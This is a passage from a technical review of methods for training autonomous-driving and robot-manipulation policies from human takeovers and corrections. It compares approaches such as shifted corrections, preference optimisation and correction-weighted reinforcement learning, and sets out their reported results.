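| Acts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so only the collapse at a delay of 32 steps is beyond doubt. The random misses were also fairly mild, because a gate that misses 80% of steps still catches a continuing error after five steps on average.

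The researchers then used a gate that triggered a takeover only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by hovering away from the ground, so it never landed. Pronovost and colleagues show that, among policies that never cause a takeover, RLIF's objective prefers only those with more varied actions. A single policy remains if the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, but many useless policies also remain if the supervisor objects to only one kind of mistake.

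RIFT landed successfully under the same gate because the earlier policy already had some ability to land. But when the gate depended only on the craft's horizontal state, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which that gate did not check for. RIFT also barely improved an earlier policy that the researchers had trained only to avoid takeovers and that landed about half the time. These tests disadvantage RLIF more than normal use would, because a supervisor's corrections would normally include some landings.

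The highway results suggest that human supervisors can cause the same problem. When a takeover comes late, EIL counts the early part of the error as good driving, which may explain why its policy did so badly there. The problem is not limited to EIL, since LfDI without the loss on noisy human actions drove even faster and ended 99% of its runs early. Both learned from takeovers with too little other training signal to show that fast driving was dangerous.

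Spencer and colleagues expected a badly chosen window to make EIL perform about as well as HG-DAgger. That was roughly true at the roundabout and the intersection but not on the highway, perhaps because a fast, crowded road leaves less time between an unnoticed error and a crash. Zhu and colleagues cannot link particular crashes to particular lapses of attention because they did not count the errors that supervisors missed.

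The runs without a supervisor offer more direct evidence. LfDI automatically gives the worst label to any such run that ends in a crash or off the road, whether or not a person would have foreseen it. Adding these runs cut the share of runs that ended early from 50% to 34%. Some of the gain may come from having more data of any kind, but the result fits the idea that a policy needs failure labels that do not depend on a supervisor's attention. Developers can let a car crash to collect such labels only in simulation. On a road, they could instead use hard braking by other drivers or a measured distance to other vehicles.

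A reward for completing the task, as in Res-HIL, would stop a robot from hovering, and RIFT's link to an earlier policy can preserve skills that the supervisor never comments on. But if the earlier policy followed other cars too closely without yet causing a crash, and supervisors had grown used to this, neither addition would train the new policy to leave a larger gap.

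## Moving late corrections earlier in time

A policy can learn from LfDI's learned cost which steps before a takeover were probably bad. But the log has no example of what the car should have done in those steps, because the driver had not yet acted. A developer can try to supply the missing example by moving the driver's correction to an earlier point in the recording.

### Backtracking

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version of this idea in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. Their method, backtracking, assumes that the supervisor took some time to react and also applies the corrective action to the steps during that delay. They also split the policy into two levels, one that predicts a situation to reach shortly afterward and one that chooses the actions to reach it. This makes the policy less sensitive to the exact timing of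 each action.

The right delay is hard to choose. In the earlier example, a car drifts right at 0.3 metres per second and the driver takes over after 3 seconds. If the developer assumes a delay of 1 second, the new labels start when the car is already 0.6 metres off centre. If the developer assumes 5 seconds, the policy learns to steer left during 2 seconds in which the car was driving correctly. Since takeover delays vary with the situation, any fixed value will be wrong for many takeovers.

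Another option is to spread the human signal over several earlier steps. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that TAMER, a framework in which a person rates an agent's behaviour while it acts, can use a probability distribution to describe how long the person takes to respond. Each earlier step receives a share of the rating equal to the probability that the person was responding to it. If the delay is equally likely to be one or two seconds, the steps one and two seconds before the rating each get half the credit. This works for ratings, but a swerve averaged over two possible starting times may not avoid the obstacle.

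*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) uses a language model to turn the user's comments about the robot's mistake into new actions for the pre-takeover window. The robot's steps before that window stay unchanged. Ordinary takeover logs contain no such comments.

### Takeover logs from production cars

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective form of backtracking on logs from production cars. They work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese carmaker Changan. The cars drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai with a driver or safety tester supervising. At each takeover, the car saved the sensor data, the policy's plans and the human's driving from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. After discarding recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers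 and about 4 million frames.

Navigation problems, such as failing to follow a right-turn instruction, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other issues. These categories describe what the driver was dealing with, but do not show that the takeover was needed.

The policy uses seven cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Ten times a second it proposes 32 paths for the next 6 seconds, and another part of the network selects one. The usual training target for a frame is the path the car took over the following 6 seconds. For a frame 4 seconds before a takeover, this target contains 4 seconds of the policy's driving followed by 2 seconds of the driver's correction. A policy that copies the whole target learns to make the error and then correct it.

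### Shifting a correction

To bring the correction forward, Ren and colleagues calculate a new path:

shifted(s) = recorded(s + Δ) − recorded(Δ)

Here recorded(s) is the car's position s seconds after the current frame, measured from where the car is now, and Δ is the size of the shift, which is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The first term skips the next Δ seconds of the recording, so the correction starts Δ seconds sooner. This path would begin at a place the car has not yet reached, so subtracting recorded(Δ) moves its start to the car's present position. Later positions from the log fill the end of the path, so it still covers 6 seconds.

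Shifting the driver's recovery path to an earlier frame can make the correction too large. Suppose a car drifts to the right, and the driver starts to recover when it is 0.9 metres right of centre, moving it 0.9 metres left. If a developer shifts that path 2 seconds earlier, to a frame in which the car was only 0.3 metres right of centre, the path ends 0.6 metres left of centre. The overshoot equals the distance the car drifted during those 2 seconds.

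Shifting a correction 2 seconds earlier also makes the manoeuvre start 20 metres sooner along the road if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. This helps if the driver should have changed lanes sooner, but on a bend it makes the car turn 20 metres before the road curves. In two of the four examples that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a nighttime right turn and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths leave the drivable area.

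Moving a correction earlier also leaves the recorded movements of other road users unchanged, even though they might have reacted to the earlier manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the shifted paths as proposals and do not claim that they show what would have happened.

A shifted path may also begin at a speed or heading that the car does not have. The method rejects the path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, and uses a random variation of the recorded path instead. These limits are loose enough that an accepted path could require the car to lose 4.5 metres per second instantly, which is as much as a driver slows by braking at 3 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds.

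The hazard may not be visible at the earlier time. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 1 second before the takeover, moving the correction 2 seconds earlier pairs an evasive manoeuvre with images that show no pedestrian. A policy trained on such examples could learn to swerve for no visible reason.

### Choosing which target to use

A shifted correction can be worse than the recording, so the method compares 134 candidates for each frame: the five shifted paths, the recording itself, the policy's 32 plans, and three random variants of each plan. The variants stretch or shrink the plan along and across the road. For example, a variant that covers 30% less distance in 6 seconds represents slower driving. If the takeover was unneeded, one of the policy's own plans may be the best target.

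A neural network called the scorer rates the candidates using features of the scene from the car's sensors. During normal driving and after takeovers, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the 6 seconds before a takeover, this training signal has only a tenth of its usual weight, and an additional loss lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives:

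loss = ln(1 + e^(R − A))

R is the recorded path's score, and A is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores, weighted toward the high ones. The loss is about 2.1 when R is 2 points above A and about 0.1 when R is 2 points below A.

This loss penalizes every recorded path that leads into a takeover. That makes sense if the takeover was late, because the path contains the system's error, or if it was unneeded, because the path contains the driver's needless correction. But if the driver took over promptly and for a good reason, the loss lowers the score of a path that may have been a good target. The loss also does not indicate which alternative is best, so the scorer must rely on what it learned from normal driving and from drivers' behaviour after takeovers.

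Ren and colleagues therefore replace the recorded path as the training target only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate's score is more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced 34.39% of the targets in that window. They then retrain the parts of the policy that propose and select paths. For each frame, training adjusts the proposal closest to the target, which reduces the risk of averaging a path to the left with one to the right. The scorer does not run in the car, so the method adds no computation there.

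They tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. Its chosen paths were on average 1.56 metres from the expert's over 6 seconds, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained without the additional loss and 5.00 metres for random choices. The best candidate was 0.33 metres away on average, and the scorer chose it in 12% of frames. The additional loss evidently improved the scorer, but the test does not cover the seconds before a takeover, when the method uses the scores.

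### Results in reconstructed scenes

To test the retrained policy, the researchers reconstructed scenes from takeover logs kept out of training. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which builds a moving three-dimensional scene from recorded sensor data. The simulator moves the car according to the policy's plans and generates what its cameras and lidar would detect from each new position. A run succeeds if it passes automated checks, including that the policy produces a valid path and that the car doesn't hit another road user, an obstacle or a curb.

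The main comparison covers 587 scenarios. In the table, "direct imitation" means training on the recorded paths, including those before takeovers. The number of scenarios in each category is calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Deployed policy | Direct imitation | Refined targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
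| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Bypassing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation succeeded in 26 more scenarios than the deployed policy, and training on refined targets succeeded in 63 more. Even imperfect takeover recordings were therefore useful for training, but changing about a third of the targets before takeovers made them much more so. In one scenario, the deployed policy braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian. The policy trained on refined targets braked earlier and harder, reaching about 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

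Direct imitation did worse than the deployed policy by five scenarios when another vehicle cut in and by one when the car had to bypass an obstacle. This would be expected if the policy had learned to respond late, but the differences were small. Three other retraining methods also did worse than the deployed policy in cut-ins, including one that chose its replacement targets from the policy's own plans. Late human corrections may therefore not fully explain the results.

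Other ways of using the scorer or changing the targets gave smaller improvements. Training the policy directly to increase the scorer's ratings reached 77.34% overall. Choosing targets by fixed rules reached 75.13%, and adjusting the recorded paths to satisfy predefined costs and constraints reached 71.89%.

Ren and colleagues also tested their method with parts changed. The first five rows of the table use 594 scenarios and the last four use 591, so the full method has two slightly different results.

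| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five shifts, no variants of the policy's plans | 73.23% |
| One shift (0.5 s), three variants per plan | 75.25% |
| Three shifts (up to 1.5 s), three variants per plan | 75.93% |
| Five shifts (up to 2.5 s), three variants per plan: full method | 81.48% |
| Five shifts, five variants per plan | 78.62% |
| Recorded takeover paths treated as preferred | 76.31% |
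| Scorer trained only to match recorded paths | 77.16% |
| Unrestricted replacement | 79.36% |
| Full method | 81.39% |

Shifting did not help without the random variants. With five shifts and only the policy's original plans as alternatives, the success rate was 73.23%. In the main comparison, a version with neither shifts nor variants reached 73.42%. The scorer apparently needed better alternatives when a shifted correction was unsuitable.

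With three variants per plan, adding the 1-second and 1.5-second shifts gained four scenarios, and adding the 2-second and 2.5-second shifts gained another 33, so many drivers may have been at least 2 seconds late. However, the researchers report one figure for each version and no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so some of the larger gain could be due to chance. They also did not test shifts longer than 2.5 seconds.

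Unrestricted replacement, which removes the 6-second window and the score margin, changed 77.87% of the targets but had a lower success rate than the full method. A slightly higher score evidently does not always make a candidate a better example.

The most direct test of the assumption about human behaviour is a comparison with a scorer that treats the recorded takeover paths as preferred, an approach inspired by the preference training in TakeAD. Using this scorer led to 30 fewer successful scenarios than the full method. This supports treating the path into a takeover as suspect, even though it includes the start of the driver's correction.

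### How far to trust the simulated gains

In these tests, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this simplification by running four driving policies in reconstructed scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the policy's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of those 195 were rear-end crashes, in which a recorded vehicle drove into a car that was no longer following its recorded path. The number of collisions that were the policy's fault did not change significantly. The four policies ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although the differences between neighbouring policies were too small to be reliable.

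Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) reports a similar comparison for the company's robotaxi software. The share of ordinary scenes that ended without a collision was 92.32% with replayed traffic and 98.94% with reactive traffic. This difference of 6.6 percentage points is about as large as the 6.3-point difference between refined targets and direct imitation in the study by Ren and colleagues.

As in Waymo's simulations of takeovers, replayed traffic can hide collisions as well as create them, so the refined policy could be better or worse than its score. All the policies were tested on the same recordings, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the exact differences between their scores.

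The reconstructed sensor data also become less accurate as the car moves away from its recorded path. In one test by Li and colleagues, a policy's object-detection score when the car was 3 metres to the side of that path was 88% of its score on the path, even after a network had repaired the images. A retrained policy that starts a manoeuvre much earlier may therefore have to drive using less realistic images.

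The pass criteria that Ren and colleagues list do not cover comfort, unnecessary braking, or whether the car takes the correct turn, although navigation was the most common reason for takeovers in the production logs. The researchers also report no road trial of the retrained policy. Their results are good evidence that refining the targets reduces failures in these reconstructed scenes, but they do not show how much safer the cars would be in traffic.

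### Other sources of earlier actions

A simulator can supply new actions for the seconds before a takeover without moving the human correction. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used a simulated supervisor with access to the positions of nearby vehicles. They first checked its plans for the pre-takeover window by simulating the next few moments. Some plans would still have led to a collision despite the earlier response, because the supervisor usually braked along its planned route even when the car needed to steer around the hazard.

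The method also tries paths that move the car sideways, away from the other road user. At junctions it considers slowing down as well as stopping. It keeps only plans that stay in a permitted lane and avoid a collision in the simulation, and falls back on full braking if it finds none. It discards examples from before the takeover if the road user responsible for the later collision is not yet visible to the policy. This handles the case of the pedestrian behind the van, which a fixed shift does not account for.

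With this training, the policy completed 73.29% of the simulated test routes. Without the examples from before takeovers, it completed 67.73%, close to the original policy's 67.27%, so learning only from what happened after the takeover apparently helped little. However, the method's short simulations assume that other road users do not react to the car.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving VLA that describes its next action in words before producing a path. For the second before each takeover, they gave it a written warning, such as an instruction to stop, but no path to copy, because their simulated supervisor had not yet acted. Adding these warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, while the success rate barely changed, from 68.04% to 68.35%. A warning avoids the overshoot of a correction shifted earlier, but it doesn't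 show the model how hard to brake. The one-second window also suits a simulated supervisor with fixed takeover rules better than human drivers, whose delays vary.

For robots, later versions of the policy can propose the missing actions. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, take situations in which an earlier policy was in control and ask policies trained on more corrections what they would do there. If the later policies agree closely enough, the newest one's action becomes the centre of a range of acceptable actions:

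distance from the new action ≤ r × distance between the new and old actions

For these new labels, r is 1. If the old policy moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the right and the new one would move it 1 centimetre to the left, any action within 3 centimetres of the new action is acceptable, which just includes the old action. Human corrections get a smaller range because Li and colleagues consider them more reliable.

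On a real tomato-picking task, the method succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 40% for a similar method that did not use the relabelled data. Both methods had the same human feedback and training budget. The method does not need an estimate of the supervisor's delay, but it depends on later policies having learned a better response. If every correction began late, the training data may contain no examples of early avoidance, and successive policies may all make the same mistake.

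## Using corrective actions as evidence instead of targets

If a driver brakes too hard, a policy that copies the correction after it has been shifted earlier learns to brake too hard sooner. A developer can instead treat the corrective action as evidence about the right response and decide how much weight to give it. Some methods still copy corrections but change the weight of each recorded step. Others make the policy only somewhat more likely to take the corrective action, use the action to set a range of acceptable ones, or use a reward to judge whether it was good.

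### Weighting and filtering

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, rely on corrections even more heavily than ordinary cloning does. Their system, Sirius, sorts recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's steps in the pre-takeover window, and the robot's other steps. It then trains the policy to maximise the average of

w(c) × ln π(recorded action | situation), where w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

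Here π is the probability the policy gives to the action, P(c) is the share of the data in class c, and P\*(c) is the share the developer wants it to have. Sirius sets the share of corrections to 50% and the share of the pre-takeover window to zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest.

Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains 2,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 corrective steps, 600 pre-takeover steps and 6,400 other robot steps. Each demonstration step then has a weight of 1, each corrective step 5, each pre-takeover step 0 and each other robot step about 0.47. A corrective step counts more than ten times as much as one of the other robot steps.

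The researchers set the window to 15 steps because their operator took about 2 seconds to react on average. They tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. They report that after three rounds, its success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm than that of the best earlier methods. One of those methods had already raised the share of corrections to half, but put all other steps in a single class. The improvement over that method therefore probably came from protecting the demonstrations and discarding the pre-takeover steps, rather than from giving corrections extra weight.

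In simulation, success peaked when corrections made up half of the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that too many corrections leave the data less varied. This fits the FailPoint-X experiment, in which a policy trained only on corrections became slow in ordinary situations.

The weight depends only on a step's class, so a clumsy correction counts as much as a skilled one. Because a single operator supervised each task, any habit of that operator's would appear in every correction and receive the extra weight too.

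In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a filter to this scheme. Their robot has an arm and a five-fingered hand, and the operator controls both during a takeover. If an attempt contains several takeovers, they keep only the part of the recording from the last takeover until the robot completes the task. They argue that such attempts contain incoherent actions that could interfere with the policy's training.

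The filter is also a rough test of quality, because it removes corrections that did not prevent another takeover and keeps one that ended in success. But it discards a good early correction if the robot later needs another takeover for an unrelated reason. And as FailPoint-X showed, a successful correction can still teach the policy to be slow.

Han and colleagues then give corrections half the training weight, as Sirius does. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts after three rounds, each of which added ten recordings per task.

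| Training | Pulling out a tissue | Grasping a plush toy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 2 | 0 |
| More demonstrations | 15 | 7 |
| Corrections without extra weight | 16 | 4 |
| DexHiL | 19 | 13 |

The extra weight made a clear difference for the toy, but the differences for the tissue could be due to chance. The table does not isolate the effect of the filter. Each correction also took only about 3 seconds to collect, compared with 10 seconds for a demonstration. By the third round, Han and colleagues had used 13 minutes of human work instead of 20.

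### Making good actions more likely and bad ones less likely

Preference learning assumes only that a corrective action was better than what the robot had been doing, while copying treats it as the best action available. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version from language-model training, compares two answers to the same prompt. Such pairs are rare in robotics because a robot that has knocked over a cup, for example, can't return to the same situation to try something else.

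Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, therefore label actions individually. Their method, HAPO, labels the robot's last 10 steps before a takeover as undesirable. Demonstrations, corrections and the robot's other steps count as desirable. For each action, HAPO calculates

r = ln [ π(action | observation) / π_ref(action | observation) ]

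where π_ref is the policy at the start of the training round. It then maximises

- λ_D × σ(r − z) for a desirable action
- λ_U × σ(z − r) for an undesirable action

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term z uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from π_ref overall. λ_D and λ_U are weights.

If z is 0 and the weight is 1, HAPO gives a corrective action a score of k / (1 + k) when the policy has made it k times as likely as before. Doubling the action's probability raises the score from 0.50 to 0.67, a second doubling raises it to 0.80, and a third to 0.89. Under behaviour cloning, every doubling improves the objective by the same amount. HAPO therefore limits how strongly a single clumsy correction can influence the policy, although the policy still moves towards it.

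HAPO's weights address a problem with VLAs that divide each movement into numbered intervals and predict the number. Ordinary training treats a neighbouring interval as just as wrong as a distant one, even though choosing the neighbouring one would barely change the robot's movement. HAPO converts the prediction back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. Desirable actions count more when the policy's prediction is far from them, and undesirable actions count more when it is close. This could give extra weight to poor corrections, because an operator who slips or follows another plan may also produce an action far from the policy's prediction.

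Human operators supervised the robots in these experiments. On four simulated tasks, with 50 supervised runs each, the average success rates were:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 40.5% |
| Copying the supervised runs (DAgger) | 39.0% |
| Sirius weighting | 39.5% |
| Desirable and undesirable labels, without HAPO's weights | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

In tests with a real robot arm fitting a square piece onto a stick, HAPO raised the success rate from 65% to 85%, while copying left it at 65%. When the researchers varied the stick's position, the initial policy succeeded in 25% of attempts, the copying policy in 10% and the HAPO policy in 55%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

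Copying also made the policy worse at tasks it had already learned. After training on altered versions of three simulated tasks, average success on the originals fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with copying and to 28% with Sirius weighting, but rose to 45.3% with HAPO. Xia and colleagues attribute part of this difference to π_ref, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. The copying methods had no such constraint, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from treating corrections as preferences. Adding the same constraint to copying would make the comparison fairer.

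### Takeovers by a driving program

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines copying with learning from preferences for cars, but its takeovers came from a rule-based program called PDM-Lite rather than from people. PDM-Lite reads the exact positions of other road users from the CARLA driving simulator, whereas the policy works from camera images. It runs in the background and takes control for 2 seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. The researchers discarded the few recordings in which PDM-Lite drove badly.

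In each round, the policy first copies the program's actions. Then, for each situation in the new takeovers, training compares the program's action with the one the policy considers most likely:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ln π(program's action) − ln π(policy's top choice)] − m ) + ln σ(−m)

Both β and the margin m are 0.1. The final term is a constant that makes the loss zero when the program's action is already the policy's top choice. Suppose the program brakes for an obstacle, and the policy gives braking a probability of 40% and steering around it 35%. The preference step changes nothing because braking already ranks first. Further training to copy the program's action would keep raising the probability of braking and could eliminate steering as an alternative.

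The table shows results on 220 simulated routes. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. Success means finishing on time without violations.

| Training after the initial policy | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Copying, then preferences | 65.85 | 34.88% |

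Preferences alone raised the success rate more than copying alone. Using both raised it slightly further, by only about four routes over preferences alone. Liu and colleagues argue that starting with copying gives the policy some ability to respond, which preference training can then refine. After four rounds, the driving score reached 71.39 and the success rate 40.83%.

These gains might not carry over to human takeovers. PDM-Lite scores 96.25 on the same benchmark, so it is usually safe to assume that its action is better than the policy's. The robot operators' corrections were much less reliable. If drivers' corrections were as unreliable, many of TakeAD's preference labels would be wrong. A developer could allow for this by leaving out pairs in which the two actions are nearly the same or the driver's action does worse in simulation.

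Gao and colleagues also used PDM-Lite as the supervisor when they trained their driving VLA, TakeVLA. After copying the takeovers and learning the written warnings, TakeVLA goes through reinforcement learning instead of preference training. For each recorded scene, it generates eight responses, and a simple simulation follows each one for 2 seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. At every simulated step, the reward is

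−(distance in metres from PDM-Lite's path) − 30 if the car overlaps another road user

Later steps count less, with a discount factor of 0.9. Driving 1 metre from PDM-Lite's path throughout adds up to a penalty of about 6.9, while an overlap at the last step alone adds about 10.5. The policy can therefore lower its total penalty by leaving the supervisor's path when this avoids a collision.

Adding this training raised the driving score only from 87.25 to 87.79 in the first round, and the average time to collision from 7.99 to 8.16 seconds. Rewarding closeness to PDM-Lite's path without penalising collisions reduced the time to collision to 7.54 seconds, so staying close to even a very capable supervisor's path was not enough to preserve the safety margin. Over three rounds, all the steps together raised the driving score from 84.79 to 89.72.

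TakeVLA performed best when takeover data made up 20% of the samples in supervised training, well below the 50% that Sirius uses for corrections. TakeVLA had already learned from about 3.1 million frames of driving, so it probably had more skill to lose.

### Where corrections agree

A person may control one part of a movement precisely and let another vary. Someone plugging in a charger has to line it up sideways within a millimetre or so, but can approach the socket at different speeds. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates which parts of a correction are consistent and constrains the policy more tightly on those parts.

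BEE starts from a VLA that stays fixed. The VLA proposes a short sequence of movements, and a small network, the residual policy, adjusts the proposal before the robot acts. A separate correction model learns only from human corrections. For each dimension i of the action, such as one joint of the arm, it predicts the average change μᵢ that a person would make to this proposal and the standard deviation σᵢ of those changes. The residual policy then chooses an action a that maximises

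Q(s, a) − η × (squared distance between a and the proposal)

subject to

(1/D) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − proposalᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, η sets how strongly the policy stays near the VLA's proposal, and D is the number of dimensions. The constraint measures how far the action is from the predicted human correction. Dividing by the variance σᵢ² makes distance count more in dimensions where people's corrections are consistent.

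Suppose an action has two dimensions. When people correct a certain proposal, they move it 4 millimetres to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 millimetres forward, with a standard deviation of 6. The limit ε is 0.3, the value that Zhao and colleagues used for a charging task. If the critic favours moving 4 millimetres left and 8 forward, the constraint has a value of

½ × (0² / 2² + 4² / 6²) = 0.22

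and allows the action. If the critic favours moving 8 millimetres left and 4 forward, the value is

½ × (4² / 2² + 0² / 6²) = 2

and the action is far outside the limit. With no error in the other dimension, the policy may depart from the predicted correction by about 1.5 millimetres sideways or 4.6 millimetres forward. In practice, the limit is not absolute. Training adds a penalty that grows in situations where the policy keeps exceeding it.

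Corrections on a real robot showed this kind of pattern. In the charging task, the human corrections had about three times as much spread on the least consistent of the arm's seven joints as on the most consistent. The correction model's predicted spreads followed the same order across joints on recordings kept for testing.

Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always turns the gripper too far, or all drivers brake late, the corrections have low variance and BEE holds the policy close to that error. Zhao and colleagues suggest using multiple operators in future work. Pooling their corrections would add variance where their habits differ, which would loosen the constraint.

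Opposite corrections are also a problem because the correction model can average them. If half the supervisors go 2 metres left and half go 2 metres right, the predicted average is straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. For a one-dimensional action, the constraint's value is then 1 for either human choice, above the limit of 0.3. With seven dimensions and no error in the other six, the value is 0.14, so the policy could choose either side. The correction model can also avoid predicting the average if the VLA's proposal already leans left or right and people usually correct it towards that side.

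### How BEE compares with its baselines

The tests covered three tasks on a real two-armed robot and one in simulation. Every method used the same total number of robot episodes. For methods that could store human corrections, that total included about 20 episodes of corrections collected in advance. The table shows average success over three rounds of 20 attempts. DSRL steers the fixed VLA by changing its random input and does not use corrections. Like BEE, RLT trains a network on top of the VLA, but it replaces the VLA's stored proposal with the human action whenever someone intervenes.

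| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a phone | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The phone and cloth figures cover only the final phase that requires precision, so they do not measure how often the robot completed the whole task. RLT reached 96.7% on the phone task with about three times as much online data, which suggests that part of BEE's advantage there is faster learning. People intervened less with BEE than with RLT on all three real tasks, although they still controlled the robot for 65.3% of the training steps on the cloth task.

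When Zhao and colleagues gave every dimension the same weight, success hardly changed on the phone task but fell sharply on the packet-hanging task. Training the policy directly on the raw corrections also did much worse on the packet task. On the phone task, copying the operator's corrections with DAgger lowered success from the VLA's original 90.0% to 63.3%, whereas the corrections helped BEE reach 100%.

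### Corrections as experience

HIL-SERL, the reinforcement-learning system by Luo, Xu and colleagues that the robot-operator study used, makes almost no assumption about how good a correction is. It stores human and robot steps together in the replay data, the past experience from which it draws training examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, it also copies corrections into a second store and draws half of each training batch from there. The critic learns to match the same kind of target whoever was in control:

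target = task reward + γ × Q(next situation, policy's next action)

Corrections give the robot experience of situations it might not have reached alone. The task reward eventually raises the estimated value of the actions in a correction if they lead to success, but not if the person drops the object.

This takes time when the only reward comes at the end of a task, and HIL-SERL did not learn within the short runs of the robot-operator study. It also scored 0% on two tasks in the BEE experiments, but there it trained its policy from scratch while BEE started from a VLA, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either method uses corrections.

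After studying operators, Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL, which adds a small bonus at each step under human control. The bonus encourages exploration near the corrections, but the task reward still determines which actions are best in the long run.

With an ordinary critic, the bonus leaks backwards. The target would be

task reward + bonus + γ × Q(next situation, policy's next action)

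and because Q on the right already includes later bonuses, the steps that led to a takeover inherit them.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic ignores the bonus, and its target is

y_task = task reward + γ × Q_task(next situation, policy's next action)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the present step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

y_opt = task reward + b × [1 if a person is in control, otherwise 0] + γ × Q_task(next situation, policy's next action)

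In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.1 per step, the start of the correction now gains 0.1 instead of about 1.8, and the steps before the takeover gain nothing. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. Q-OIL still trains the policy to copy the corrections, but only through a small additional term with a weight of about 0.1.

The size of the bonus determines how clumsy the policy's actions can be. In simulation, the researchers used a bonus of 0.025. Twenty steps from the goal, an action that wastes three steps lowers the task value by about 0.024, so the bonus can make it look slightly better than the best action. An action that wastes ten steps lowers the value by about 0.08, which is more than the bonus can offset.

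When the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, success remained stable with two critics but fell at the higher bonuses with one critic. The separation is imperfect because raising a neural network's value for one situation may also raise its value for similar ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention that this spread can let the bonus influence exploration beyond the corrections.

### Results on real robots

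One person supervised Q-OIL on a real robot arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than those of other reinforcement-learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Each evaluation had only 10 to 20 attempts.

They then applied Q-OIL to a pretrained VLA on two tasks that needed both arms. In one, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open a backpack's side pocket and put the bottle in. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour them into a beaker. The VLA learned from 25 demonstrations per task and then stayed fixed while a smaller network learned to adjust its movements. The baseline used the task reward and copied the corrections, but had no bonus.

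| Task | Full success, baseline | Full success, Q-OIL | Human control in training, baseline | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack (30 attempts) | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans (10 attempts) | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods did much better than the VLA on the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. They differed on the harder second part. The backpack difference is too large to be chance over 30 attempts, but the coffee difference is only four successes in ten attempts. The published takeover counts for the backpack, 36 without the bonus and 17 with it, appear to come from one training run each, so another run could give different results even with many more test attempts.

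### What each method needs

The methods that trust the corrective action less usually need another source of information to replace it. The table shows what they require and how much data some of their tests used.

| Method | Use of the corrective action | Task reward | Critic | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius | Copies it with extra weight | No | No | Corrections equal to a third of the initial demonstration steps in each of three rounds |
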